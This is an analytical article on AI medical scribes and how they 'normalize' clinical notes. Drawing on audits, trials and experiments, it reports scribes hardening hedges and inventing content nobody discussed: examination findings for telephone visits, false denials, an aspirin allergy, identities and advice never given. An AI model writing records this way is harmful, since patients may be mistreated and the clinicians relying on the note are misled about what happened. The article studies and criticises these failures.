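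The models could often recognize doubt when asked about it. Given 500 short extracts one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the right level of doubt to 78.4%. Du and colleagues infer that the models can identify hedges but don't prioritize keeping them when aiming for short, fluent text.

A common automatic measure of text similarity barely reflects the problem, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have little idea that so many doubts were disappearing. For Gemini's clinician summaries, the stricter prompt raised the similarity score from 84.7% to 86.5%, while the share of findings that kept their original level of certainty rose from 45.6% to 62.5%.

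Nearly all the changes made findings sound more certain. With the ordinary prompt, the models made only 1% to 2% of findings more tentative. But the test made that imbalance likely, because it included no findings the source stated as definitely present, so it couldn't detect a model adding "possible" to one. Shortening also produces this drift, because a model that cuts words from "possible pneumonia" will probably leave "pneumonia", even if it has no bias toward definite statements.

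The figures may also overstate hardening. More than a third of the marked phrases were plain negatives such as "no" and "denies", which express no doubt. The researchers explain how they looked for each finding in the new text, but not how they judged the wording around it. If a patient version turned "no evidence of pneumonia" into "we did not find pneumonia", the scoring might have counted the negative as lost. The program that marked the phrases also made mistakes. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of its labels and found 82% correct.

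Most importantly for scribes, the sources were hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, not conversations. People who write such reports tend to choose hedges with care. In speech, people also say "I think" or "probably" out of politeness or habit, and a scribe has to work out which of these express real doubt. Loss of doubt could therefore be more or less common in visit notes than in this test. The benchmark shows that language models can drop hedges on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how often ambient scribes do so.

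### What scribes put in the gaps

A hardened statement starts from something that somebody said. In other cases, the conversation contains nothing to support what the scribe writes.

Telephone visits provide the clearest examples, because nobody can examine a patient by telephone. Fox and colleagues identified ten consultations in which the transcript showed that no examination took place but at least one product recorded examination findings. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. The auditors describe these errors as patient history rewritten as examination findings, so the description of the rash may well have been accurate, but a later reader would think that a clinician had seen it. The auditors couldn't calculate a rate for telephone visits because they didn't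 know how many of the other consultations were remote.

Gaps arise in face-to-face visits too, because a doctor may say very little during an examination. Good Morning America reports that doctors now say their findings aloud for the scribe, but that this can be insensitive when a patient is anxious and the examination is uncomfortable. If the doctor stays quiet, the software has no findings to put under the examination heading.

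False denials fit normalization better than most other cases in the audit. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the clinician found swelling and redness, yet the note recorded that the patient denied both. Notes often list denied symptoms, as in "denies fever, chest pain or shortness of breath", so a denial is both the usual wording and the more common finding. Fox and colleagues found false denials in four consultations.

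In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the patient received this advice during the visit. Notes normally include advice about risks, so the error makes the visit look more complete than it was. If the patient later had a bleed, the record would wrongly show that the clinician had warned them of the risks.

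Scribes sometimes fill gaps with unusual details. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Most people aren't allergic to aspirin, so a scribe that always chose the most likely answer would have written "no known allergies". The invented allergy could lead doctors to withhold aspirin from someone who might be having a heart attack. The model may have written "aspirin" because the word often appears in notes about chest pain, but the audit can't establish that.

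The products also invented identities in 34 consultations. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note called him "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug and not a typical name. These cases fit a broader tendency of scribes to fill in missing information with something definite, which may or may not be the usual answer.

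Invented dates are easier to overlook. One patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note had it "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The product had used the date of the auditors' test as the date of the visit. A scribe in a real clinic would normally have the visit date and could convert "yesterday" correctly. Vaguer expressions are harder to convert. In another consultation, "last December" became December 2025, which conflicted with the age the patient had given.

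The products in the audit had no patient records, and a record would probably have prevented many of the invented identities and some of the invented dates. Excluding the main groups of these errors still leaves 140 of the 565 notes with a confirmed failure, down from 177.

### The part that templates play

A template has the same headings for every visit, so it creates a gap when a topic doesn't come up. If nobody mentions smoking, a note written from scratch can leave it out, but a note with a smoking heading has a blank. The software can leave the blank, write "not discussed" or make something up.

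A trial on Australia's Gold Coast suggests that scribes sometimes invent details. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, followed 100 hospital outpatient clinicians who used a scribe in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% had seen fabrications, including drug allergies, weight, blood pressure, living arrangements and smoking status that nobody had discussed. These are all common headings in a clinic note. The paper doesn't give the invented values, so it's unclear whether "non-smoker" appeared more often than "smoker".

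The trial also produced one of the more direct descriptions of normalization in everyday use. Memon and colleagues report that the scribe sometimes gave the wrong weight to parts of a conversation and favored particular diagnoses and their typical features. One doctor wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". These are impressions, and only 16% of those surveyed, about seven people, reported bias of any kind. But they are what one would expect if a model settled on a familiar diagnosis and then described the patient to match.

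Filling in headings can also make a note look better. Before the trial, a senior clinician on the project team compared 18 AI notes with doctors' own notes of the same visits. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Much of that thoroughness may have been real, because doctors in a hurry leave things out. But a scribe that always put something under each heading would also score well, unless the reviewer checked every entry against the transcript.

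Templates can also leave things out. In 22 consultations audited by Fox and colleagues, one product omitted the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. In one of them, the clinician said that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note contained the advice for it but no diagnosis. The omissions occurred with both of the product's templates, one detailed and one short, so the auditors attribute them to the product's note format. The two templates had almost the same number of confirmed findings per note, 0.447 for the detailed one and 0.461 for the short one, which suggests that a shorter template isn't necessarily safer.

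Clinicians can sometimes design their own templates, but few have the time. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial found that designing one was slow and produced a worse note. The vendor's headings may therefore stay in place even when they suit the specialty poorly.

Reports from larger deployments are more reassuring. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a Kaiser Permanente pilot with 63,000 encounters. A minority of users reported that the tool left things out or made wrong assumptions, which physicians then corrected. Clinicians gave four or five stars to 78% of the drafts they rated, but they rated only 14% of encounters. As in the Hawaii pilot, good ratings don't rule out errors that nobody noticed.

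### Doctors do it too

A vendor could reply that doctors also fill their notes with standard phrases, and the evidence supports this. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits. The physicians believed the study was about how they worked and didn't know anyone would compare their notes with what they did.

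The notes listed far more than the observers could confirm. In the review of systems, where a doctor asks about symptoms from different parts of the body, the typical note covered 14 body systems, while the recordings supported five. Much of the difference came from the phrase "all other systems negative", or a similar one, which appeared in 97 of 177 notes. Berdahl and colleagues confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed when they counted that phrase as covering every system, and 54.2% when they ignored it. For physical examinations, they confirmed 53.2% of the body systems for which the note described something an observer could have seen.

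So to compare scribes with doctors fairly, we can't assume that doctors' notes describe visits accurately. The audit by Fox and colleagues didn't include clinicians' own notes of the same consultations, so it can't show whether scribes invent more examinations than doctors do. The emergency physicians were trainees from one program, observed between 2016 and 2018, and their habits may not be typical.

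Still, the doctors nearly always examined the area the patient complained about, and their unsupported entries were mostly for other areas. When patients came in with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of the relevant area. For the same patients, they failed to confirm 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. In the telephone visit, by contrast, the scribe invented an examination of the rash the patient had called about.

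A doctor who writes "ears normal" without looking has recorded something false, but may remember not having looked if the patient's ear later starts to hurt. This is a weak safeguard, and using an AI scribe can remove it. The scribe's only information about the examination comes from the conversation, and the doctor who signs its draft may not notice that it says "ears normal".

The software may have learned this habit from clinicians' notes. A model trained on notes in which about half of the recorded examinations can't be confirmed will learn to write "lungs clear" whether or not anyone listened. This would explain how the note for a telephone visit could include an examination, but it remains a guess because vendors rarely disclose their training data.

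The profession also doesn't simply accept the practice as a convention. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports an experiment in which actors posed as patients and noted what clinicians did. The odds of "fictitious documentation", the paper's term for recording work that wasn't done, fell by about a quarter after clinicians received feedback. If auditors treat this as a fault in clinicians' notes, it should also count as a fault in notes written by software.

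### When an inference is legitimate

Every useful note contains some inference. If a doctor says, "That's a bladder infection, so I'll give you three days of nitrofurantoin," the note can describe nitrofurantoin as treatment for the infection, even though the doctor didn't use those words. Without such inferences, a scribe would produce little more than a transcript.

People can reasonably disagree about when making a statement more definite counts as an error, and where an audit draws that line can change its results a great deal. Fox and colleagues told their AI reviewers to reject any suspected error that was a justified clinical inference or a normal documentation convention. The reviewers confirmed only 25 of 552 suspected cases in which a plan or possibility became definite, the lowest rate for any kind of error. In one example, a clinician speculated about what a patient was taking,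 the patient gave an ambiguous "yes", and two products recorded a confirmed medication list. The reviewers rejected both suspected errors, but an independent clinician who later looked at the notes without knowing this judged both to be errors.

A practical test of an entry is whether it would have been different if the facts had been. When a scribe converts "yesterday" to 9 August for a visit on 10 August, the entry passes because "two days ago" would have produced a different date. "Lungs clear" after a telephone call fails because the scribe would have written the same words whatever the patient's lungs sounded like.

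Such an entry can mislead a doctor even if it is usually correct. Suppose 100 patients telephone about a cough, and five of them have crackling in the lungs that a stethoscope would pick up. A scribe that writes "lungs clear" for everyone is right about 95 of them, but a doctor reading the notes can't tell which five need attention, and may not realize that someone still has to listen to the patients' lungs. "Not examined" is true of all 100 and shows the doctor that the examination still has to be done.

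The same applies to inferring a diagnosis from a drug. Most people who take metformin have type 2 diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition. If a patient mentions metformin without giving a reason, a scribe shouldn't record "type 2 diabetes", even though it is a sensible guess, because the entry would hide that the reason is missing and the doctor could ask for it in seconds.

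These invented examples show the difference.

| What happened in the visit | Entry that keeps the information | Entry that hides a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The patient described a red, itchy rash by telephone | Patient reports red, itchy rash; not examined | Examination: red rash |
| Noise drowned out the answer about allergies | Answer about allergies inaudible; please confirm | No known allergies |
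| The patient mentioned metformin but not the reason for it | Takes metformin; reason not stated | Type 2 diabetes |
| The doctor suspected gout and wanted a blood test | Possible gout; uric acid test planned | Gout; uric acid checked |

Standard normal phrases can also pass the test if the person adding them knows the finding. A doctor who has listened to a patient's chest without commenting aloud can add "lungs clear" to the draft, and would have written something else after hearing a crackle. The scribe has no recording of the chest sounds, so it should leave that line for the doctor to fill in.

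## How patients' own words become standard clinical language

Early in most visits, the patient explains what is wrong. The note records this account as the history of present illness, a short third-person passage that covers the symptoms, when they began and what makes them better or worse. The rewording is usually harmless, as when "abdominal pain" replaces "tummy ache". It becomes normalization when the patient's words carried clinical information and the standard phrase suggests something more ordinary.

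### One account, rewritten

In an invented example, a woman visits a doctor with her husband. "I get these turns," she says. "There's a feeling in my stomach that rises, like an elevator going down, and then the kitchen looks as if I've lived that exact moment before. I'm frightened, but not about anything. It's over in a minute." Her husband adds, "She smacks her lips, and she doesn't answer me." The doctor asks about stress, and the woman says her mother died in March. The AI scribe drafts, "Patient reports recurrent episodes of anxiety with nausea and lip smacking, lasting about one minute, in the setting of recent bereavement."

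Her account suggests focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain. The draft suggests panic attacks, which are far more common.

| What they said | What the draft has | What happens to the clue |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling rises from her stomach | Nausea | Lost, because nausea has many causes and this rising feeling has few |
| The kitchen looks as if she has lived the moment before | Nothing | Lost |
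| She is frightened, "but not about anything" | Anxiety | Changed from fear without a cause to a common complaint |
| It is over in a minute | Lasting about one minute | Kept; panic attacks usually last longer |
| Her husband sees her smack her lips and fail to answer | Patient reports lip smacking | Half lost, because the reader can't tell that she was unresponsive |
| Her mother died, which she mentions only when asked about stress | In the setting of recent bereavement | Promoted from an answer to an explanation |

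Clinical vocabulary didn't cause the problem, because a doctor could keep every clue in a note that is just as clinical and only three words longer: "Recurrent episodes of rising epigastric sensation, déjà vu and fear, lasting about one minute. Husband reports lip smacking and unresponsiveness. Mother died in March." ("Epigastric" refers to the upper abdomen.)

Doctors have reported similar errors in real notes, with scribes giving a passing remark too much weight or attributing a detail to the wrong person. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), Huang, Jelich and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. One described a patient who mentioned heartburn in passing, which the scribe then listed as the primary diagnosis. Another had a patient who remarked that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe included her leg in his note. A doctor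 who recently moved from the UK to Canada writes in the New Statesman that patients like to hear the doctor's own story, and that the scribe has recorded countless patients as having recently moved from the UK themselves.

### When the wording is evidence

Some descriptions of pain point to a cause. Pain "like an electric shock" while brushing one's teeth suggests an irritated facial nerve, and a headache that arrives "like being hit with a bat" may mean bleeding around the brain. The standard terms "facial pain" and "severe headache" are accurate but much less useful. A vivid phrase isn't always a clue. Jaiswal and colleagues give "my head is splitting" as an example of how patients in India describe symptoms, and "severe headache" is a reasonable translation of it. In their comparison of simulated consultations, 16% of turns in the Indian set contained clinical terms, compared with 24%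 and 28% in two Western sets, so scribes in India may have more everyday language to translate.

A patient's wording about self-harm can indicate how urgently they need help. "I wouldn't mind not waking up" expresses a wish, while "I've been saving my tablets" describes preparation. A note could reduce either to "suicidal ideation", and the next doctor would not know which one the patient said. Clinicians have made this kind of change without any software. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of emergency department assessments, describes a patient whose suicide attempt was recorded as "impulsive" although she disagreed. It warns that other staff may not recognize the risk when a record plays down what happened.

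Tests in Ontario found that scribes missed mental-health details, but a scribe may still record more about mental health than a hurried doctor. One of Jinoos Yazdany's slides, published with Lee's, is headed "AI scribes increase symptom documentation but decrease clinical action". The source is probably a 2026 study of psychiatric documentation in primary care listed in the talk's references. A longer list of symptoms is useful, but it doesn't show whether the scribe kept the patient's way of describing them.

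The way a person talks can itself be a sign of illness. Someone with mania may leap between topics, and someone with early dementia may lose common words. Suppose a man says, "I went to the, the place, where you get the, for the bread," and the scribe writes, "Patient went to the bakery." The note is probably accurate, but it omits his trouble finding the word, which mattered more than where he went. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) summarizes a review in which Lucas Seuren and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh warn that scribes drop hesitations and silences.

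Eleven of the 17 Toronto doctors said that scribes let them run conversations more flexibly, because the software could sort a wandering account into separate problems. This helps with talkative patients, but it could also make disordered speech look orderly. In *Clinician as editor*, Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) expect language models to make patients' stories coherent by force, and want doctors to learn to put the contradictions back.

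When a relative speaks for the patient, the note has to show whose account it is. A daughter who says that her father "isn't in pain" is reporting what she has seen, and he may still be in pain. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* includes a summary of clinicians' feedback written by a language model. According to the summary, clinicians complained that scribes mixed up statements by patients and caregivers, and that notes didn't show when information was a caregiver's impression. The summary gives no count of these complaints.

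Interpreters make this harder, because the scribe may pick up both the patient's words and a translation of them. *Beyond Time Saved* says that evaluations have only partially examined multilingual visits, visits with interpreters and visits in which relatives help make decisions. Some of the Toronto doctors got around the language problem by dictating an account in English after the patient had left. The scribe then had only the doctor's translation from memory, so an odd phrase could be lost before the software started. In India, Jaiswal and colleagues found one set of recordings from real consultations, with 162 files from psychiatry-related visits in English, Hindi and Kannada. It isn't public, and it is mainly for testing speech recognition, so it wouldn't show what happens to patients' wording in notes.

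### What language models did to 300 personal stories

The most detailed measurements of this kind of rewriting come from outside medicine. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used 300 first-person stories averaging 244 words, including Reddit posts, written recollections and oral history transcripts. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrote each story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked only for a rewrite, another asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and the third asked it to improve the story while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone.

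The study tracked 13 features of style. With the first prompt, all three models shifted all 13 toward more formal and polished prose. The table shows seven of them, averaged across the models. The effect size is Cohen's d, which measures a change in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Feature | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
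| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% | −1.13 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |

Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made little difference. The average effect size, ignoring direction, was 1.11 with the first prompt and 1.16 when the models were told only to rewrite. Asking them to keep the author's voice lowered it to 0.76, still close to a large effect. This request reduced additions more than losses. The increase in emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%.

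In one case, asking Claude to preserve a narrator's voice seems to have backfired. The narrator had written about messaging a stranger who seemed upset, and Claude added "Something inside me shifted." The line is overwriting in a personal story, but adding a sensation the patient never mentioned to a medical note would be fabrication.

Much of this doesn't carry over to clinical notes. Notes are conventionally written in the third person, so they don't use "I" for the patient, and the number of commas doesn't affect treatment. Emotion words increased in the stories, but they might well decrease in notes, which have a dry style. The models also polished finished stories, whereas a scribe has to pick out the medically relevant parts of a conversation.

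Two results seem more relevant to scribes. First, the models removed contractions most strongly from transcribed speech, with an effect size of −1.15 for oral histories compared with −0.53 for Reddit posts. Scribes always start from speech, which is far from the style they have to produce. Second, words such as "because" became less common (−0.47) while abstract nouns became more common (+0.58). Patients often use "because" to give a reason that matters. The invented patient in the first section took amlodipine every other day *because* a daily tablet made her dizzy. A note that listed the schedule and the dizziness separately would contain both facts, but a doctor might treat the dizziness as a new problem and tell her to take the tablets every day.

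An automatic similarity score might not reveal this loss, just as it might not reveal lost hedges. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. A history that lost one "because" would probably score at least as high as the rewrites did.

### What people say when a scribe is listening

A scribe may also change the conversation itself. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients who seemed to hold back because of the recording. One patient with a sensitive problem didn't want it recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the file. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him. Another doctor usually didn't bring up the scribe at very sensitive appointments, to avoid adding to the patient's stress.

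These are doctors' impressions, and a doctor can't easily tell what a patient has left out. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that patients may hesitate to mention substance abuse, domestic abuse or mental health problems. But only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical, and by its own account its analysis of risks rests largely on opinion pieces. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, a survey from before one medical center introduced a scribe, 13% of the 1,330 comments about concerns expressed negative feelings about being recorded, though disliking being recorded doesn't mean a patient would withhold anything. A stronger test would randomly assign visits to have a scribe or not, then compare how often patients mentioned alcohol, violence or thoughts of suicide.

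The result would also depend on what the AI scribe replaced. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points out that software can replace a human scribe who would otherwise be in the room during an intimate examination. Some patients may speak more freely to a doctor and a microphone than to two people.

Doctors also change what they say. When patients point and say "it hurts here", some Toronto doctors now repeat the location aloud in anatomical terms. The transcript therefore contains clinical wording before any model starts to write, and in this case the wording is more precise than the patient's. But doctors also keep alarming thoughts to themselves. One told a patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and only later documented a large mass, fixed to the chest, that was "concerning". If the doctor had forgotten to add this, the note would have contained only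 the gentler version, even with a perfect record of the conversation.

### The note was never a transcript

Altschuler and colleagues argue that the clinical note was never the neutral, technical record that scribe companies take it to be. In the early 19th century, patient records were long stories about particular people. Forms and shared terms gradually replaced them as doctors came to prefer general and precise descriptions. Today's notes also have to serve insurers, lawyers and patients who read their own charts, and some clinicians leave out possible diagnoses to avoid worrying patients.

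Angela Woods, Kirsten Ostherr and Eivind Engebretsen take a similar view in a Lancet article, which Durham University's *ambient scribes as narrative technologies* summarizes. They compare a scribe to another clinician in the room, who selects what to include and brings assumptions, rather than to a stenographer. If they are right, a vendor can't defend a note by saying the software only wrote down what was said.

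The same argument weakens the case against scribes, because doctors' own notes also select and interpret. Yazdany's slides show two histories that the rheumatologist considers typical for one patient with lupus. The one from before the scribe has three short statements, about skin lesions, joint pain and blood pressure. The scribe's version records that the patient tried a lower dose of an immune-suppressing drug, became more tired and went back to the old dose. It also mentions a toenail that turned black after a trip, advice from a Chinese medicine provider, and dizziness on higher doses of amlodipine. The histories come from different visits, and one doctor chose them, so they can't show what scribes usually do. But the second is a good example of a scribe preserving atypical content that a busy doctor might have left out. Yazdany lists "Patient voice captured" among the lessons of the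 talk.

Standard terms also help whoever reads the note next. A neurologist will recognize "rising epigastric sensation" faster than a remark about an elevator, and a colleague who doesn't know the local slang can still understand the standard term. So a scribe has to translate, but it should avoid terms that would also fit a different illness. "Anxiety with nausea" fits both panic attacks and seizures, so the doctor can't use it to tell them apart.

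*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the signed notes and found that both everyday and clinical terms were less dense in the signed versions. The researchers conclude that clinicians mainly condense and organize the text instead of replacing lay phrases with professional ones. If so, the scribe's choice of term will often stay in the chart unless the doctor deletes the whole sentence.

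### Quoting the patient

Quotation marks can preserve a patient's exact words, but in medical records they can also suggest that the writer doesn't believe the patient. Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, read 600 notes from a clinic in an American city. One physician wrote that a patient took albuterol, an inhaled drug, for "chronic bronchitis", and the quotation marks cast doubt on both the diagnosis and the patient. Other physicians quoted patients' grammar or dialect for no medical reason, such as by writing that a bandage had got "a li'l wet".

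Doctors are more likely to quote some patients than others. In *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), an analysis of 9,251 notes, the odds that a note contained at least one quotation were 48% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 22% higher for women than for men. But doctors often quote patients without expressing doubt, so Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) left quotations out of *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, their study of 13 million notes. They counted more explicit terms, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian". Fewer than 1% of notes contained language that undermined a patient's credibility, but the odds were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients.

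Such wording can affect treatment. Goddu, O'Conor and Lanzkron (2018), in *Do words matter?*, randomly assigned medical students and trainee doctors to read a neutral or a stigmatizing note about an invented patient. Those who read the neutral note viewed the patient more positively and chose more aggressive pain treatment. This suggests that a scribe could help some patients by replacing a doctor's loaded phrasing with neutral clinical language, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of quotation marks.

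Standard language can also convey doubt. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* notes that doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years and that trainees learn these words as part of the job, so they may not notice how the words sound to a patient.

Some evidence suggests that doctors add more of this language than scribes do. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. Terms from a list of potentially stigmatizing language appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed sections. The list is crude, because it includes "control" and "failure", which doctors use in harmless phrases such as "blood pressure control" and "heart failure". The word "apparently" is more revealing, because it appeared 1,148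 times in the signed sections but at most 38 times in the drafts, given that it wasn't among their 30 most frequent terms.

A doctor can use "apparently" to sneer at a patient's account or to warn that it is unconfirmed. A doctor who writes "apparently fainted at work" may mean that nobody in the room saw it happen. If the scribe drops the word, the note is more respectful, but the reader may take a secondhand report as established fact. A word count doesn't distinguish these uses, so we can't say whether the drafts were fairer to patients or just more definite.

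Quoting a patient is easiest to justify when the words describe a symptom that no standard term captures. For the woman with the seizures, quoting "like an elevator going down" would give a neurologist useful information, while quoting "turns" would only show how she talks. The scribe could also leave out the quotation marks and write, "She describes a feeling that rises from her stomach, like an elevator going down."

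## What audits of the notes have counted

Single cases show that a scribe can make a note more ordinary than the visit was, but finding out how often this happens takes an audit, in which reviewers count the errors in a set of notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test AI summaries of medical text, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must reflect real differences between systems, but auditors can also produce a large difference by changing what they count as an error.

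### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues describes how it counted in unusual detail. The auditors ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were mock UK primary care visits with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the auditors wrote the other 40.

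AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. Claude and a second model, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute the candidate errors, and a third model, GPT-5.4, settled their disagreements.

| Step | Candidate errors left |
|---|---|
| Claude searches every note | 13,678 |
| Claude drops those it rates as unimportant | 5,898 |
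| The panel of models tries to refute the rest | 618 |

The 618 confirmed findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different passes often caught the same mistake, so the auditors estimate about 265 distinct errors, roughly one for every two notes. They graded 476 findings as critical, but earlier steps had already removed most of what looked minor, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of all scribe errors are that serious.

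Of the notes from the 30 consultations with planted details, 18.3% had a confirmed error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from the UK mock visits, so those 30 consultations didn't raise the overall rate.

The share of notes with confirmed errors also differed by product, at 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. The product with the lowest rate worked from a written transcript, while the other two worked from a recording. This gap is consistent with mishearing causing many of the errors, but the products differ in other ways, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them.

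Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had confirmed. One, a physician and an author of the audit, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. This is good evidence that most of the confirmed errors are real, although the clinicians checked only 33 of the 618.

The samples also included 13 candidate errors that the models had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or the clinicians tended to agree with anything flagged. We can't tell which from the audit, because nobody added deliberately baseless candidates to the samples.

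The audit's design has other limits. None of the consultations took place in a live clinic, and the products had no patient record to work from. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidate errors that Claude dropped as unimportant, or measured how many errors it missed. The auditors also sell tools for evaluating AI, but they didn't use their commercial products in the audit, and they have published the method so others can run it.

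### How one instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the review standard. They had Claude re-review 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors, using the same evidence but a different instruction.

Under the original, strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if it could defend doing so or if it was uncertain. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable. "Strict" here means a higher bar for counting something as an error, so a strict review finds fewer errors.

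| Review | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, Claude alone | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Strict, GPT-5.5 alone | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Strict, full panel | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient, Claude alone | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates that were confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept everything the full panel had confirmed and added 889 more. The choice of model had a smaller effect, but it still doubled the share of notes with an error. If one vendor reports 28% and another reports 97%, their notes could be equally good.

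Neither figure is the true rate. The lenient review confirmed 88.5% of the candidates that involved text under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% for the panel, but a misplaced sentence may deserve correction without being worth counting as a failure. The strict instruction, however, made an exception for documentation conventions and justified inferences, and a normalized entry is easier to defend on those grounds than a strange one because readers would expect it. Strict review may therefore discard more normalization than other kinds of error, though the experiment didn't test this.

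The panel was also lenient about where a fact appeared. A model re-examined 40 suspected omissions that the panel had rejected. The panel had rejected 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Under that rule, a medication list could omit that a patient takes amlodipine every other day as long as the history mentioned it, even though a doctor renewing the prescription might read only the list.

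### When a plausible guess counts as correct

Augnito, a company that sells documentation software, has argued that many supposed hallucinations are sound medical reasoning. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the company had a language model write notes from 100 transcripts, then had an AI judge check each claim in the notes under two rules.

Under the first rule, the judge flagged any claim that nobody had explicitly stated. On average, it flagged 35.2% of claims. Under the second rule, the judge also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and "medically reasonable" inferences. It could now consult medical reference data and look for support in every section of the note. The average fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

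The literal rule was too strict. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because nobody had said "emesis", the medical word for vomiting, and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Fixing mistakes like these must account for some of the drop, but the paper doesn't report how much. The similar human average doesn't prove that the second rule is right either, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims but disagree about which ones.

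Under the second rule, the judge also accepted statements based on how such visits usually go. One note described the patient as "alert, in no acute distress", and the judge accepted this as a standard phrase for someone with normal vital signs. The printed transcript contains no vital signs. The judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if symptoms persisted. The doctor had never mentioned a referral, but guidelines recommend one.

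The same note contains a less obvious example. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but not how much, and the note recorded "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so that figure is correct only if he smoked a pack a day. If he smoked two, he would have 30 pack-years, above the 20 that US guidelines require for lung cancer screening. The paper's list of example claims doesn't include this one, but a judge could easily have accepted it as a reasonable inference.

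Reviewers who accept reasonable guesses can miss normalization completely. Suppose a scribe adds 20 details that nobody mentioned, of which 15 are what you would expect and 5 are surprising. A reviewer who counts every added detail as an error finds 20 errors, three-quarters of them toward the usual. A reviewer who accepts reasonable guesses counts only the 5 surprising details and concludes that the scribe makes only unusual errors.

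Augnito's second rule counts contradictions and unsupported doses or frequencies as errors, so it should still catch some normalization, such as "daily" in place of "every other day". It is most likely to miss entries that fill a gap or turn a suspicion into the most probable diagnosis.

Auditors could allow inferences from what the patient said without allowing every likely guess. The note's diagnosis of an ulcer was based on the patient's reports of burning pain and months of daily ibuprofen, and different answers would have led to a different diagnosis. But nothing in the conversation supported the note's statement that the patient smoked a pack a day.

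### Counting notes, sentences and errors

Audits also use different denominators. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at a Californian health system to rate scribe drafts from their own visits. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check notes sentence by sentence. Biro and colleagues had residents mark errors in notes of visits they had just acted out.

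| Audit | Notes | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from scripts read aloud | The residents who played the doctor | An error in 70% of notes; 2.9 errors per note |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from live visits | The physicians who saw the patients | A problem in 32% of notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, from mock consultations | Two clinicians for each note | 1.47% of note sentences fabricated; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
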